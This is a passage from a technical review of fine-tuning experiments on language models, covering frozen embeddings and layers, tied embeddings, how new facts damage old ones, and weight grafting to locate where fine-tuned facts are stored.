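Korean text is an extreme case, so Han and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on two sets of instructions with example answers, Alpaca in English and KoAlpaca in Korean. Each cell below gives the percentage of forgetting removed, with the percentage change in learning in brackets.

| Model and data | Input embeddings frozen | Output embeddings frozen | Output embeddings slowed by a higher $\epsilon$ | Attention frozen | Feed-forward frozen |
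|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M, English | 1.6 (0.0) | 2.7 (−1.2) | 14.6 (−0.1) | 16.0 (−1.0) | 27.9 (−5.8) |
| Pythia 410M, Korean | 6.6 (+1.1) | −3.7 (+3.0) | 29.8 (+6.2) | 42.7 (−0.7) | 8.2 (−23.1) |
| Pythia 1.4B, English | 0.8 (+0.2) | 0.3 (+0.1) | 5.6 (−0.3) | 7.0 (−0.5) | 39.7 (−3.7) |
| Pythia 1.4B, Korean | −1.4 (+0.5) | −1.6 (+0.5) | 33.1 (+0.9) | 30.2 (+0.4) | 47.8 (−16.3) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, English | – | 11.6 (−3.1) | 6.0 (−1.0) | 17.2 (−1.5) | 44.8 (−15.4) |
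| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Korean | – | 46.9 (−3.9) | 43.3 (−1.4) | 15.5 (+0.1) | 26.1 (−26.3) |

Freezing the input embeddings changed how much the two Pythia models learned by no more than about 1%. Freezing the output embeddings reduced their learning only slightly. Freezing the feed-forward layers, which the next section covers, was the only restriction that reduced learning by much.

The table has an odd result for the Korean instructions, where completely freezing the Pythia models' output embeddings did not reduce forgetting, but merely slowing their updates removed about 30% of it. Han and colleagues suggest that a complete freeze also prevents the output embeddings of common tokens from adjusting in a way that protects the model's older abilities. This is possible, but the experiment they cite changed only the embeddings of tokens missing from the new data, so it does not test the explanation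 directly.

LoRA normally leaves the output embeddings frozen. A comparison on Korean text shows how much of its reputation for gentle training comes from freezing them. The numbers are changes in loss, with LoRA at rank 16.

| Output embeddings during LoRA | Qwen2.5 0.5B: forgetting | Qwen2.5 0.5B: learning | TinyLlama 1.1B: forgetting | TinyLlama 1.1B: learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.121 | 0.233 | 0.062 | 0.321 |
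| Trainable | 2.820 | 0.194 | 1.018 | 0.319 |
| Trainable, with a higher $\epsilon$ | 0.252 | 0.266 | 0.077 | 0.336 |

Making the output embeddings trainable multiplied Qwen's forgetting by 23 and TinyLlama's by 16. Qwen's loss on English and code rose by 2.82, which means it typically gave the right token about one seventeenth of its former probability. The LoRA runs used a learning rate ten times as high as ordinary fine-tuning, which makes any drift worse. LoRA's low rank also protected the models. Training all of TinyLlama's other weights at that learning rate, with only the output embeddings frozen, raised forgetting to 5.13 and made the model worse at Korean.

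Anyone comparing two LoRA runs should check whether both kept the output embeddings frozen. If only one did, a difference in how much earlier knowledge the models retain may be unrelated to the new facts.

### The trap of tied embeddings

When a model has tied embeddings, $e_t$ and $u_t$ are the same vector, and its gradient is the sum of the two formulas above. Training on Korean text therefore changes the input embedding of "bridge" too, although the word never occurs in the text.

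In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) measured both parts of this sum while training a tied version of OLMo 1B from scratch. About 70% of the gradient came from the output side over the first 1,000 steps. They also fitted a linear map between the matrix of a trained tied model and each matrix of an untied one, then compared them. The average cosine similarity was 0.72 with the output embeddings and 0.53 with the input embeddings.

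The two finished models were trained on different versions of their dataset, so tying may not explain all of the difference. When Lopardo and colleagues multiplied the gradient from the input side by five, the similarity to output embeddings fell only from 0.384 to 0.369 after 10,000 steps. Still, the change was in the predicted direction, and a tied matrix seems to act mainly as a set of output embeddings.

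If a tied model learns less with its embeddings frozen, the experiment cannot show whether the cause was the fixed input embeddings or the fixed way of scoring answers. This problem affects Qwen's figure of 46.9% in the instruction-tuning table, which Han and colleagues attribute to tying. Making only the output embeddings trainable doesn't solve it, because that creates a second copy of the matrix, which changes the model's design. This happened in the LoRA test on Qwen, so the similar result for the untied TinyLlama is important.

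Tying can differ within a single family. According to Lopardo and colleagues, the Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters have tied embeddings and those with 8 billion or more do not. A freezing experiment tried on the 4-billion model is therefore a different experiment when repeated on the 8-billion one. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3-Base and OLMo 2 as untied.

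Freezing the embeddings of a very small model leaves little of it to train. In Pythia, whose input and output embeddings are untied, the two together make up 73% of the weights at 70 million parameters but only 9% at 2.8 billion.

### When freezing costs something

Freezing the embeddings does little harm when the new material uses familiar tokens. A tokeniser would probably split "Dunmarrow" into tokens the model already has, so the other layers can learn to recognise the combination. Freezing does more harm when fine-tuning adds tokens to the vocabulary, because their embeddings are still untrained.

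An early experiment shows how much of a new language a model can learn through its embeddings alone. *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* (Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama, 2019) starts with a BERT-style model of about 110 million parameters trained only on English.

1. They froze all its layers and trained a new set of token embeddings on Wikipedia text in a second language.
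2. They went back to the English embeddings, froze those, and trained the layers on an English task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.
3. They swapped in the embeddings of the second language and tested the model on the same task in that language.

The model's accuracy averaged 67.8% over 15 languages, including English, compared with about 33% for guessing and 71.1% for models that had read both languages from the start. In English, it scored 83.1% after learning the task with frozen embeddings, about the same as the bilingual models. So it could learn a new task without changing its embeddings, although it had needed new ones for a new language. If the English embeddings had changed while the layers learned the task in the second step, the layers might no longer have fitted the other language's embeddings. *UNKs Everywhere* (2020) later used the same recipe as a comparison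 when adapting multilingual models to new scripts.

More recent work finds that training only the new embeddings recovers most, but not all, of the performance a model loses when its vocabulary is expanded. In *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026) roughly doubled the vocabulary of LFM2-8B-A1B, a tied model with 8.3 billion parameters, so that it could write languages such as Hindi and Thai with fewer tokens. Each new token's embedding started as the average of the embeddings of its old pieces. This change lowered the model's average score on several benchmarks by 5.8 points. Training only the new embeddings, on 600 billion tokens, recovered 4.8 of those points, and the model recovered fully only after they trained all its weights on another 400 billion tokens.

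During the first stage, Smith and colleagues froze the embeddings of the old tokens because these drifted harmfully when the layers could not adapt to them. They did not try training the layers with the new embeddings frozen at their starting values, so the 5.8-point drop is from before any training, not from a run with the new embeddings frozen.

*Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation* (2025) offers an explanation for why the layers have to change too. If "numpy" becomes one token, attention layers that learned to process "num" followed by "py" no longer receive that sequence. Invented words seem easier to add, because the layers haven't already learned to process them as other tokens. In *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026), training only the embeddings of new words on 1,000 artificial sentences gave a competitive loss on test sentences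 and no forgetting on Wikipedia text. The lack of forgetting is almost guaranteed, since the Wikipedia text doesn't contain the new words and every other weight stayed the same.

Setting the gradients of embeddings to zero does not always freeze them, because weight decay can still shrink them, so it is worth checking after training that frozen embeddings have not changed. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes adding tokens for Indian languages to an untied model, training only the new embeddings on about 3 billion tokens, and confirming that the old ones remained bit-for-bit identical.

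### A frozen probe with trainable embeddings

Researchers also freeze weights to measure what a model had learned before fine-tuning. They train a probe on the frozen model and conclude that the base model already encoded whatever the probe can decode. This conclusion doesn't follow if the embeddings can still change.

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) tests whether small models learn who did what to whom just from predicting text. Griffiths and Musolesi trained four models on Wikipedia articles, then gave them sentences with questions to answer by marking words in the sentence. For "The dog took a long walk in the park" and the question "Who took a walk?", the model had to mark "the dog". The score, F1, measures the overlap between the marked words and the correct ones, up to 100.

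The main test froze the attention and feed-forward layers and trained a small answer layer and the token embeddings. A comparison test did the same with models whose layers had random weights. The embeddings were left trainable because the special token separating the question from the sentence had not been used that way before. A stricter control froze every token embedding except that token's.

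| Size without embeddings | Embeddings trainable: pre-trained layers | Embeddings trainable: random layers | All but one frozen: pre-trained layers | All but one frozen: random layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 36.4 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 24.4 |
| 3.2 million | 39.6 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.4 |
| 18.9 million | 43.6 | 25.5 | 30.5 | 27.8 |
| 56.7 million | 44.7 | 26.1 | 31.6 | 28.0 |

With trainable embeddings, the pre-trained layers outperformed random ones by 12 to 19 points. Freezing the embeddings reduced this advantage to 2.7 and 3.6 points for the two larger models, and the two smaller ones had no significant advantage. Some captions in the paper describe the main test as training only the answer layer, so a reader could easily miss that the embeddings were trained too. The embeddings make up nearly nine tenths of the smallest model's weights.

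The frozen layers must have handled word order, because an input embedding contains no information about it and can't distinguish "the dog bit the child" from "the child bit the dog". Models with random layers also scored no better when their embeddings could change, which is further evidence that the embeddings did not learn the task by themselves. Training may have adjusted the embeddings to draw on an ability that the layers already had, in which case the strict control underestimates what the models had learned from Wikipedia. Griffiths and Musolesi also suspect that one trainable token is too little for the smallest models. The main test alone could not have distinguished between these possibilities.

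### What learning with frozen embeddings shows

If a model learns about Dunmarrow while its input and output embeddings are frozen, the change lies in its other weights, but that doesn't show whether the model has integrated the concept or only learned a format for its answers. The Pythia models learned from Alpaca's example answers almost as well with their embeddings frozen as with them trainable, and much of what such examples teach is a manner of answering.

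The change may also be close to the embeddings. The first block could in effect supply an input embedding for the city, just as it could make up for the frozen embeddings in Bochkov's models. The last block can add a fixed vector $d$ to $h_L$ at every position. Ignoring the final rescaling, this changes the score of each token $t$ by $u_t \cdot d$. If $d$ points towards words like "flood" and "pump", the model will produce them more often whatever city the text is about, even though no embedding has changed and the model has stored nothing about Dunmarrow.

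## Training only the attention or only the feed-forward layers

Models can learn much with their embeddings frozen, so the attention and feed-forward layers must be able to learn most of what fine-tuning teaches. Researchers have frozen one kind of layer and trained the other to see which learns new facts and which learns a new way of answering. Training only the attention layers gave very different results from training only the feed-forward layers. But these experiments are better evidence about what a layer can learn under particular training conditions than about where a model stores knowledge.

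### Known, unknown and held-out facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest experiment, in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They borrowed its design from Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who had found that models begin to get old facts wrong as they learn new ones. They used Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and questions about four relations from Wikipedia, such as the country a place is in and the language of a work.

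Kaplan and colleagues asked the base model each question 20 times, varying the example questions in the prompt. They called a fact known if the model always answered correctly and unknown if it never did, and left out the rest. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts together and measured three accuracies.

1. Known facts from the training data. The model already had these answers, so it only needed to learn how to give them.
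2. Unknown facts from the training data. To get these right, the model had to store something new.
3. Held-out facts, which the base model knew and the training data did not contain. Errors here show that training has damaged the model's recall of old facts.

When every weight could change, the model learned the format in the first one or two passes through the data, and held-out accuracy peaked at 93%. It then began to learn the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points. A run with only known facts ended at 95.8%, so the unknown facts caused the drop, not fine-tuning itself.

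The researchers repeated the mixed run with most of the model frozen. Qwen's feed-forward layers have three matrices instead of two. The "gate" and "up" matrices together compute the coefficients, and the "down" matrix holds the values.

| Weights trained | Known facts | Unknown facts | Held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: query matrices only | 0.912 | 0.006 | 0.901 |
| Attention: key matrices only | 0.944 | 0.006 | 0.927 |
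| Attention: value matrices only | 0.920 | 0.005 | 0.901 |
| Attention: output matrices only | 0.941 | 0.006 | 0.925 |
| All attention | 0.946 | 0.010 | 0.931 |
| Feed-forward: down only | 0.956 | 0.086 | 0.918 |
| Feed-forward: gate and up only | 0.977 | 0.242 | 0.883 |
| All feed-forward | 0.997 | 0.941 | 0.782 |
| Everything | 0.990 | 0.946 | 0.780 |

When only the attention layers were trainable, the model learned to answer the questions but picked up just 1% of the new facts. Its held-out score of 0.931 is better evidence that it learned the format than its score on the known training questions, because a model can also get those right by memorising them again. The feed-forward run may have done this, since it got 99.7% of the known facts in its training set right but missed more than a fifth of the held-out ones.

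Training only the attention layers taught the model the format but almost none of the facts, while training only the feed-forward layers taught it both. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that format learning belongs in attention. It does show that a model can learn a format while learning almost no facts, so an attention-only run is a useful comparison. If a model with only its attention trained on the Dunmarrow documents writes about the city just as a model trained without that restriction does, writing that way probably didn't require storing new facts.

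Kaplan and colleagues used a weak test of whether the model had learned the unknown facts. They asked the same questions they had trained on, so the 94% accuracy could consist entirely of isolated associations. They also report these freezing results for only one model. In one appendix passage, they claim that training the whole attention block does not prevent forgetting, which contradicts both the table and their main text.

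They did try attention-only training on ordinary instructions, using 15,000 examples from Alpaca. A larger model rated the responses above reference answers in 47.2% of cases after attention-only training, compared with 50.5% after full training and 38.8% for the base model. The 3.3-point gap between attention-only and full training is only slightly larger than the 1 to 2 points by which repeated evaluations differed. Accuracy on 229 held-out facts was 86.0% after attention-only training and 79.5% after full training.

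Even training on known facts can make a model look less knowledgeable. Kaplan and colleagues also tracked facts that the base model sometimes produced but never as its first choice. Accuracy on these facts fell from about 16% to below 5% in the run that used only known facts for training. The model had no new facts to store in that run, so the drop probably happened because it became less likely to retrieve facts it held weakly.

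### Why new facts damage old ones

The damage to held-out facts has at least three possible explanations. Training a model to answer questions it can't answer might teach it to guess. New facts might use up space that the old ones need. Or each new fact might disturb old facts about similar things.

To separate these, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every fact in both cases, but after a million facts, held-out accuracy had fallen by 38 points with the name-like places and by only 4 with the identifiers.

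Neither guessing nor lack of space explains this difference, because the numbers of unfamiliar questions and new facts were the same. Replacing the real countries with invented ones made almost no difference, so the damage depended more on the subject's name than on the answer.

The researchers then made names with one or two random pieces and trained on 10,000 facts of each kind. The similarity in the table is the average cosine between the new names' last-layer vectors and those of real cities, measured before fine-tuning.

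| Names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One random piece | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Name-like places also resemble each other, so the model may have had to change more to tell them apart. The experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of their resemblance to real cities.

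Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a Hebbian memory, the kind that Garcia and colleagues also started from. Suppose one small training step teaches the answer $a$ for a new subject with key $k_{\text{new}}$. For an old subject with key $k_{\text{old}}$, the score of any answer $y$ changes by

$$\eta\; u_y \cdot (u_a - \bar u)\;\; k_{\text{new}} \cdot k_{\text{old}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are output embeddings, and $\bar u$ is the average output embedding, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives. The first dot product sets how strongly the step favours each answer. As with a ROME edit, the change is also proportional to the overlap between the two keys, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece moves Milan slightly towards Greece.

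Over many new facts these disturbances partly cancel. Their typical size grows with the square root of

$$S = \sum_j (k_j \cdot k_{\text{old}})^2$$

where the sum runs over the new subjects and each key has length 1. The model loses the old fact when the disturbance exceeds the margin by which the right answer led.

This account makes one wrong prediction when applied to the similarities in the table. For 10,000 name-like places, $S$ is at most 10,000, because no squared cosine exceeds 1. For a million identifiers with an average cosine of 0.45, it is at least 202,500. The account therefore predicts more damage from the identifiers, but held-out accuracy fell by 4 points with them and by 10.3 points with the names. This may be because much of the 0.45 comes from a direction that nearly all the model's vectors share. The researchers spread the invented places evenly over the countries, so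 pushes along a shared direction would mostly cancel. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative, and the measured similarities support using it only to rank names by the damage they do when the number of facts is fixed.

Learning new facts need not cause this much damage. In self-distillation, the researchers trained for one pass on known facts, kept a frozen copy of the model, and then trained on all the facts with an extra penalty:

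$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{copy}} \,\|\, p)$$

The KL term measures how far the model's next-token probabilities $p$ have moved from the copy's. With this penalty, the model learned 93.4% of the unknown facts and kept 90.8% of the held-out ones. Without it, the model learned 94.6% and kept 78.0%. Penalties on the weights protected the old facts much less, as did LoRA, whose best run kept 83.4%. In the experiment with invented places, constraining only the copy's 76 most probable tokens was enough to protect the old facts, while constraining 76 random tokens gave no protection.

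Kaplan and colleagues point out that the new facts may have disrupted only how the model retrieves the old ones, without erasing them from the weights.

### Frozen weights with changing inputs

If the feed-forward layers can learn facts on their own, freezing attention should not stop a model from learning them. Aguilar (2026) tested this in *What Should We Freeze?* with 150 invented facts, each about an entity's year, founder, place or count. The training data stated each fact in four different wordings. For each fact, Aguilar asked the model a question that was not in the training data and checked whether it gave the right answer a higher probability than nine alternatives of the same kind.

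With attention frozen, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 passed 99.0% of these tests, compared with 98.8% when every weight could change. Four other Qwen models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, scored between 97.3% and 99.2% with attention frozen. Aguilar's questions were less like the training text than those of Kaplan and colleagues, but the scoring was easier because the model only had to rank ten answers, so guessing would give 10%. Some weights outside the feed-forward layers also stayed trainable, including those that rescale the running vector.

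Freezing attention did little to protect the model's older abilities. Aguilar measured these by the model's lowest score on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 25%. The base model scored 57.7%, the model with frozen attention 35.6% and the fully trained model 26.3%. Aguilar deliberately chose a learning rate high enough to stress these abilities.

One reason for the loss is that a neuron with frozen weights can still respond differently if its input changes. If training changes the running vector by $\Delta h$, its match with the frozen neuron's key $k$ changes by $k \cdot \Delta h$, and the neuron may become active for different subjects.

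Aguilar traced these changes in a run that froze 40% of the feed-forward neurons and left attention trainable. About 49% of the change in the frozen neurons' inputs came from attention, 27% from trainable neurons, and 24% from other frozen neurons, whose outputs had changed because their own inputs had.

An image classifier without a residual stream allowed a cleaner test, because Aguilar could cut every connection from its trainable neurons to its frozen ones. The network was trained to recognise everyday objects and then to read digits. When Aguilar froze a well-chosen 70% of its neurons, accuracy on the old task was 57.3% with the connections cut, but only 5.6% with them intact. With a random 70% frozen and the connections cut, accuracy on the old task was 8.7%, so the choice of neurons also mattered. A transformer has no comparable set of connections to cut, because all its layers share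 the residual stream.

In the attention-only run, the feed-forward weights stayed fixed, but the retrained attention could send those layers different vectors and so change what they retrieved. The feed-forward layers may therefore have contributed to the new behaviour through redirection, in which changed attention draws on an unchanged store of facts.

### How attention prepares and uses a memory

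Two studies of very small models show how attention could contribute without storing the facts itself. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers to memorise random sequences of 100 ones and zeros. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The models had one attention layer followed by a feed-forward network.

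Halfway through training, the researchers replaced all the sequences with new ones. By the end, the model recalled the new sequences and had forgotten the old ones. The researchers then combined the final attention weights with the feed-forward weights saved just before the switch. Without further training, this hybrid recalled the old sequences better than chance, so the old feed-forward weights must have contained information about them. The result doesn't exclude some storage in attention, because recall can be better than chance and still far from complete.

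Attention was still essential. Given the attention layer's output, a simple classifier could usually tell which sequence the model was reading, but it was much less accurate when given the feed-forward output. The researchers also copied the model at many points in training, froze each copy's attention and trained the rest of it on unfamiliar sequences. The copies learned these sequences better when their attention outputs made them easier to tell apart. Models without working attention failed to learn the sequences at all.

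This may explain why a trained model can learn facts with its attention frozen. Its attention has already learned to combine the pieces of a name into a distinctive vector, so the feed-forward layers only have to map that vector to an answer. Freezing attention early in training, before it had learned to do this, would probably do much more harm.

In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) built a feed-forward memory that already held every fact and trained only part of the attention in front of it. A typical prompt is "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?". To answer, the model has to work out from the examples that the relation is nationality and then look up Marie Curie's.

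They proved that this training can succeed with a number of examples that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of stored facts. In their experiments, eight sequences were often enough. The attention layer learned to give equal weight to the two words in each example pair and a different weight to each pair. It could therefore learn to use the memory from far fewer examples than the memory had facts.

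Kaplan and colleagues may have seen something similar in Qwen, whose attention learned to answer questions without learning the new facts. Huang and colleagues made the task easier by having the model name the relation before it answered, and training it on the correct relation. They prove that without this step, their partly trained model can't get more than a third of the answers right. They also designed the model to store the facts in its feed-forward layer, so their proof isn't evidence that attention could not have stored them. Other theorists they cite have analysed a model in which an attention matrix stores the facts.

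### From "cannot learn it there" to "is not stored there"

The attention-only run does not prove that attention stores no facts, as the feed-forward results in the same table show. Training only the down matrices taught the model 8.6% of the unknown facts, and training only the gate and up matrices taught it 24.2%. These add up to about a third, yet training all three together taught it 94.1%. A researcher who had only trained each part separately might have concluded that the feed-forward layers could not store most of the facts.

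The groups also differ in size. In this model, the attention layers have about 0.15 billion weights and the feed-forward layers 1.16 billion, of which 0.39 billion are in the down matrices and 0.77 billion in the gate and up matrices. The four groups rank in the same order by size as by accuracy on unknown facts.

Lack of space probably doesn't explain this. If each fact requires choosing among 1,000 answers, 8,000 facts need about 80,000 bits. Nguyen and colleagues measured a capacity of 0.5 to 1 bit per weight. At that rate, the attention layers could hold at least 77 million bits, although earlier training has presumably used much of that capacity. Kaplan and colleagues also found that LoRA at rank 16, applied throughout the model, learned about 95% of the unknown facts. Based on the model's dimensions, that run trained only about 18 million parameters, far fewer than the attention-only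 run.

That LoRA run changed both kinds of layer, so it can't show what training attention alone would do. A better control would be to train two LoRA versions with equal numbers of trainable weights, one only in attention and the other only in the feed-forward layers. In this model, rank 52 in attention and rank 16 in the feed-forward layers would give each version about 14 million trainable weights.

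Kaplan and colleagues report a single learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, which they chose based on how quickly the model learned unknown facts and how much it forgot. The best rate for the whole model may be too low for a small part of it. Adam moves most weights by similar amounts at each step, so training fewer weights tends to change the output less. As an example of how much the rate can matter, Aguilar reports that two LoRA runs on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 with different learning rates learned 70.5% and 98.9% of the facts. To control for this, an experiment can try several rates for each group of weights and compare the best results.

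One group of weights may also learn facts more slowly than the other. If attention learned at a tenth of the speed of the feed-forward layers, it could look incapable of learning the facts when the feed-forward layers had finished learning them. Each run should continue until its loss on the unknown facts stops falling. Scoring the attention-only model with Aguilar's ranking test would also help, because training may have made the right answers more probable without making any of them the model's first choice.

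Redundancy creates the opposite problem. Aguilar froze all of Qwen3's attention weights and a random half of its feed-forward weights, and the model still passed 99.2% of the tests on new facts. Training the other half was evidently enough, but an unrestricted run would probably have used both halves. The next section controls for this by training without restrictions and then undoing the changes in one group of weights at a time.

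None of these controls would show where the model stored its original facts. Choe and colleagues argued that Qwen models, including this 1.5-billion-parameter one, keep many facts in early attention layers. The attention-only result does not refute that claim, because the original training used vastly more text and could change all the weights together. The attention-only transformers of Ndubuaku and colleagues are evidence that attention can store knowledge when a model is trained without feed-forward layers from the start. The freezing runs support a narrower claim, that short fine-tuning at ordinary settings puts new facts into feed-forward layers far more readily than into attention.

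### What to freeze for a given aim

Which layers to freeze depends on whether the model has to learn new facts, so published advice can look contradictory. Aguilar freezes attention to limit forgetting, while AWARe, a 2026 method that Aguilar cites, trains attention and freezes the feed-forward layers.

| Aim | What to freeze | Support | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach a way of answering with as few new facts as possible | Everything except attention | Kaplan and colleagues, in one model | Unknown facts in the training data are still unknown |
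| Teach new facts | Nothing, or only attention | Kaplan and colleagues; Aguilar | Old facts about subjects with similar names |
| Teach new facts and protect old ones | Nothing, but add self-distillation | Kaplan and colleagues, in models of up to 8 billion parameters | Held-out facts, including ones the base model knew only weakly |
| Protect general abilities by freezing alone | Attention, and the third of feed-forward weights whose changes would disturb the output most | Aguilar: the worst test score was 50.2%, against 35.6% with only attention frozen | General tests as well as the new facts |
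| Keep one layer's computation exactly the same | That layer and everything before it, including the input embeddings | Follows from the design of a transformer | The layer's output on a fixed text is identical |
| Find out whether one kind of layer can learn a fact | Everything else | Needs equal numbers of trainable weights, and several learning rates for each group | Loss on the new facts has stopped falling |
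| Find out where an unrestricted run put a fact | Nothing during training | Needs weight grafting afterwards | The fact disappears when the changes in the suspected weights are undone |

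## Finding which fine-tuned weights carry a new fact

Freezing shows what one kind of layer can learn when the others can't change. To find where a fact is stored after training the whole model, a researcher who has both the base and fine-tuned weights can combine the two models, taking some weights from each, and check whether the combination gives the new answer. This is more useful than subtracting one set of weights from the other, because most weights will have changed a little.

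### Why activation patching can mislead

Activation patching on the running vector doesn't identify which weights carry a new fact. This method runs both models on the same prompt, copies the running vector at some layer from the fine-tuned model into the base model, and checks whether the base model now gives the new answer. The running vector is the sum of everything that earlier layers have added, so the copy replaces all of it at once. If the new answer appears, the fact may have entered at any earlier layer, or attention may have brought it from another position.

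*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of activation patching. Nief's summary, *Localizing Finetuned Information in Transformers*, gives the example of copying a vector from the base model into the fine-tuned one at the last token. Copying it in an early layer may overwrite information that the model uses to select what to fetch from earlier positions, while copying it in a late layer may delete what the model has already fetched.

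Copying only the output of a single feed-forward layer does not solve the problem. Let $f$ be the layer in the base model and $f'$ the same layer after fine-tuning, and let $h$ and $h'$ be the vectors they receive. The difference between their outputs has two parts:

$$f'(h') - f(h) = \big[f'(h) - f(h)\big] + \big[f'(h') - f'(h)\big]$$

The first part comes from the layer's new weights, and the second from changes elsewhere in the model that altered the layer's input. Patching the output transfers both parts. Putting the new weights into the base model isolates the first part, because the layer then computes $f'(h)$.

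### Grafting a fixed set of weights

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, defined a graft by the formula

$$\bar\theta(\gamma) = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1-\gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the list of all weights in the base model, $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ is the same list after fine-tuning, and $\gamma$ is a mask with a 1 or a 0 for each weight. $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. If fine-tuning changes three weights from $(2, 5, 1)$ to $(3, 4, 0)$, the mask $(1, 0, 0)$ gives the grafted model the weights $(3, 5, 1)$.

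They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 tasks, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, and searched for the smallest mask that would preserve the new skill. They started from the weights that had changed most, then treated each entry of the mask as a number between 0 and 1 and adjusted these numbers by gradient descent to reduce errors on the task. In the runs with the larger training sets, fewer than 8,500 weights out of about 85 million were enough to recover at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's score on every task. On one sentiment task, the grafted model scored 92.4% and the fine-tuned model 92.3%.

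Simply grafting the weights that had changed most worked much worse for masks this small. How much a weight changes is therefore a poor guide to its importance, although the most-changed weights were a useful starting point for the search.

The result also depended on the optimiser. Panigrahi and colleagues had trained with plain gradient descent. When they used AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser, no small mask worked well until they added a penalty on the total movement of the weights. This may be because Adam takes large steps even for weights with tiny gradients, which would spread the change over many more weights than the task requires. Whether a skill can be located in a small set of weights therefore depends partly on how the model was trained.

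Searching for a mask is a kind of training, because it uses the task's own examples to choose the weights. Choosing 8,500 weights out of 85 million can encode about 125,000 bits. The search took only 100 steps, so it probably used a small part of that capacity, but Wang and Veitch's objection to optimised edits still applies. A successful mask shows that a few fine-tuned weights can produce the behaviour, but not that the fine-tuned model relied on them. The grafted models were, however, better calibrated on the single-sentence tasks, where their confidence differed from their accuracy by 2.5 points on average, compared with 7.5 for the fine-tuned models.

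### Swapping weights from one token to the next

A static graft uses the same weights at every position in the text. It cannot show whether a changed feed-forward layer matters when the model reads a name or later, when the model is about to answer. Nief and colleagues therefore let the mask depend on the position as well. For each component $c$ of the model, such as one weight matrix, and each position $t$, the weights are

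$$\theta_c(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_c^{\text{ft}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1 \\ \theta_c^{\text{pre}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0 \end{cases}$$

This is possible because the only information a transformer uses from earlier positions when it processes a new token is their attention keys and values, which it can store.

1. Start with the base model and an empty store of keys and values.
2. At each token, replace the chosen components with their fine-tuned versions.
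3. Run the model on that token. Its attention layers read the stored keys and values, whichever weights produced them, and add new ones to the store.
4. Put the base weights back and go on to the next token.
5. After the last token, read off the probabilities for the next one.

Grafted positions also use the fine-tuned input embeddings, but the output embeddings come from the base model. Using the fine-tuned output embeddings instead gave a similar pattern, so the results don't depend on changes in how the model scores its vocabulary.

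The researchers chose the grafted positions and components by hand instead of searching for a mask that worked, and every grafted weight has the value ordinary training gave it. The method is therefore less open to the objection that a good enough edit can succeed almost anywhere.

### Two routes to a new fact

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 (1.2 billion parameters), GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), Gemma 1.1 (about 2 billion) and Pythia (2.8 billion). Each of their three datasets had 1,000 facts about who starred with whom in a film. One used invented films with real actors, another used invented films with invented actors, and the third used real films with their casts shuffled. They used templates to produce the training texts, which were short articles and question-answer pairs.

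In one record, Robson Green and Paige Turco star in an invented 2018 drama. The test prompt would be "Robson Green starred in a movie with", and the model should continue with "Paige". Top-5 accuracy is the share of prompts for which the right name is among the model's five most probable next tokens.

The researchers first grafted all the weights at chosen positions. The table shows the results for this kind of prompt, and its third column lists the explanation that each result rules out.

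| Positions with fine-tuned weights | Top-5 accuracy | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| None | Near zero | The base model already knew the pairs or could guess them |
| "Robson Green" and "with" | Nearly as high as the fine-tuned model, in all four models | The words in between also need changed weights |
| Only "Robson Green" | Good in some cases, with the strongest effect in GPT-2 XL | Where accuracy is good, the last token needs changed weights to produce the answer |
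| Only "with" | Good in some cases, much better in Gemma and Llama than in the others | Where accuracy is good, the name needs changed weights |
| All except "Robson Green" and "with" | Near zero, in all four models | The words in between provide another route that works by itself |
| All except "with" | Near zero, except in GPT-2 XL | In the other three models, unchanged weights at the last token can reliably use what the earlier positions supply |

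The third and fourth rows correspond to two routes, enrichment and recall at the last token. In enrichment, the fine-tuned weights add information about the co-star to the running vector while the model processes the name, and the base model's weights can then extract that information at the last token. Geva, Bastings and colleagues found a similar first step in the recall of facts from original training. In recall at the last token, the base model processes the name without adding anything about the new film, and the fine-tuned weights retrieve the co-star just before the answer.

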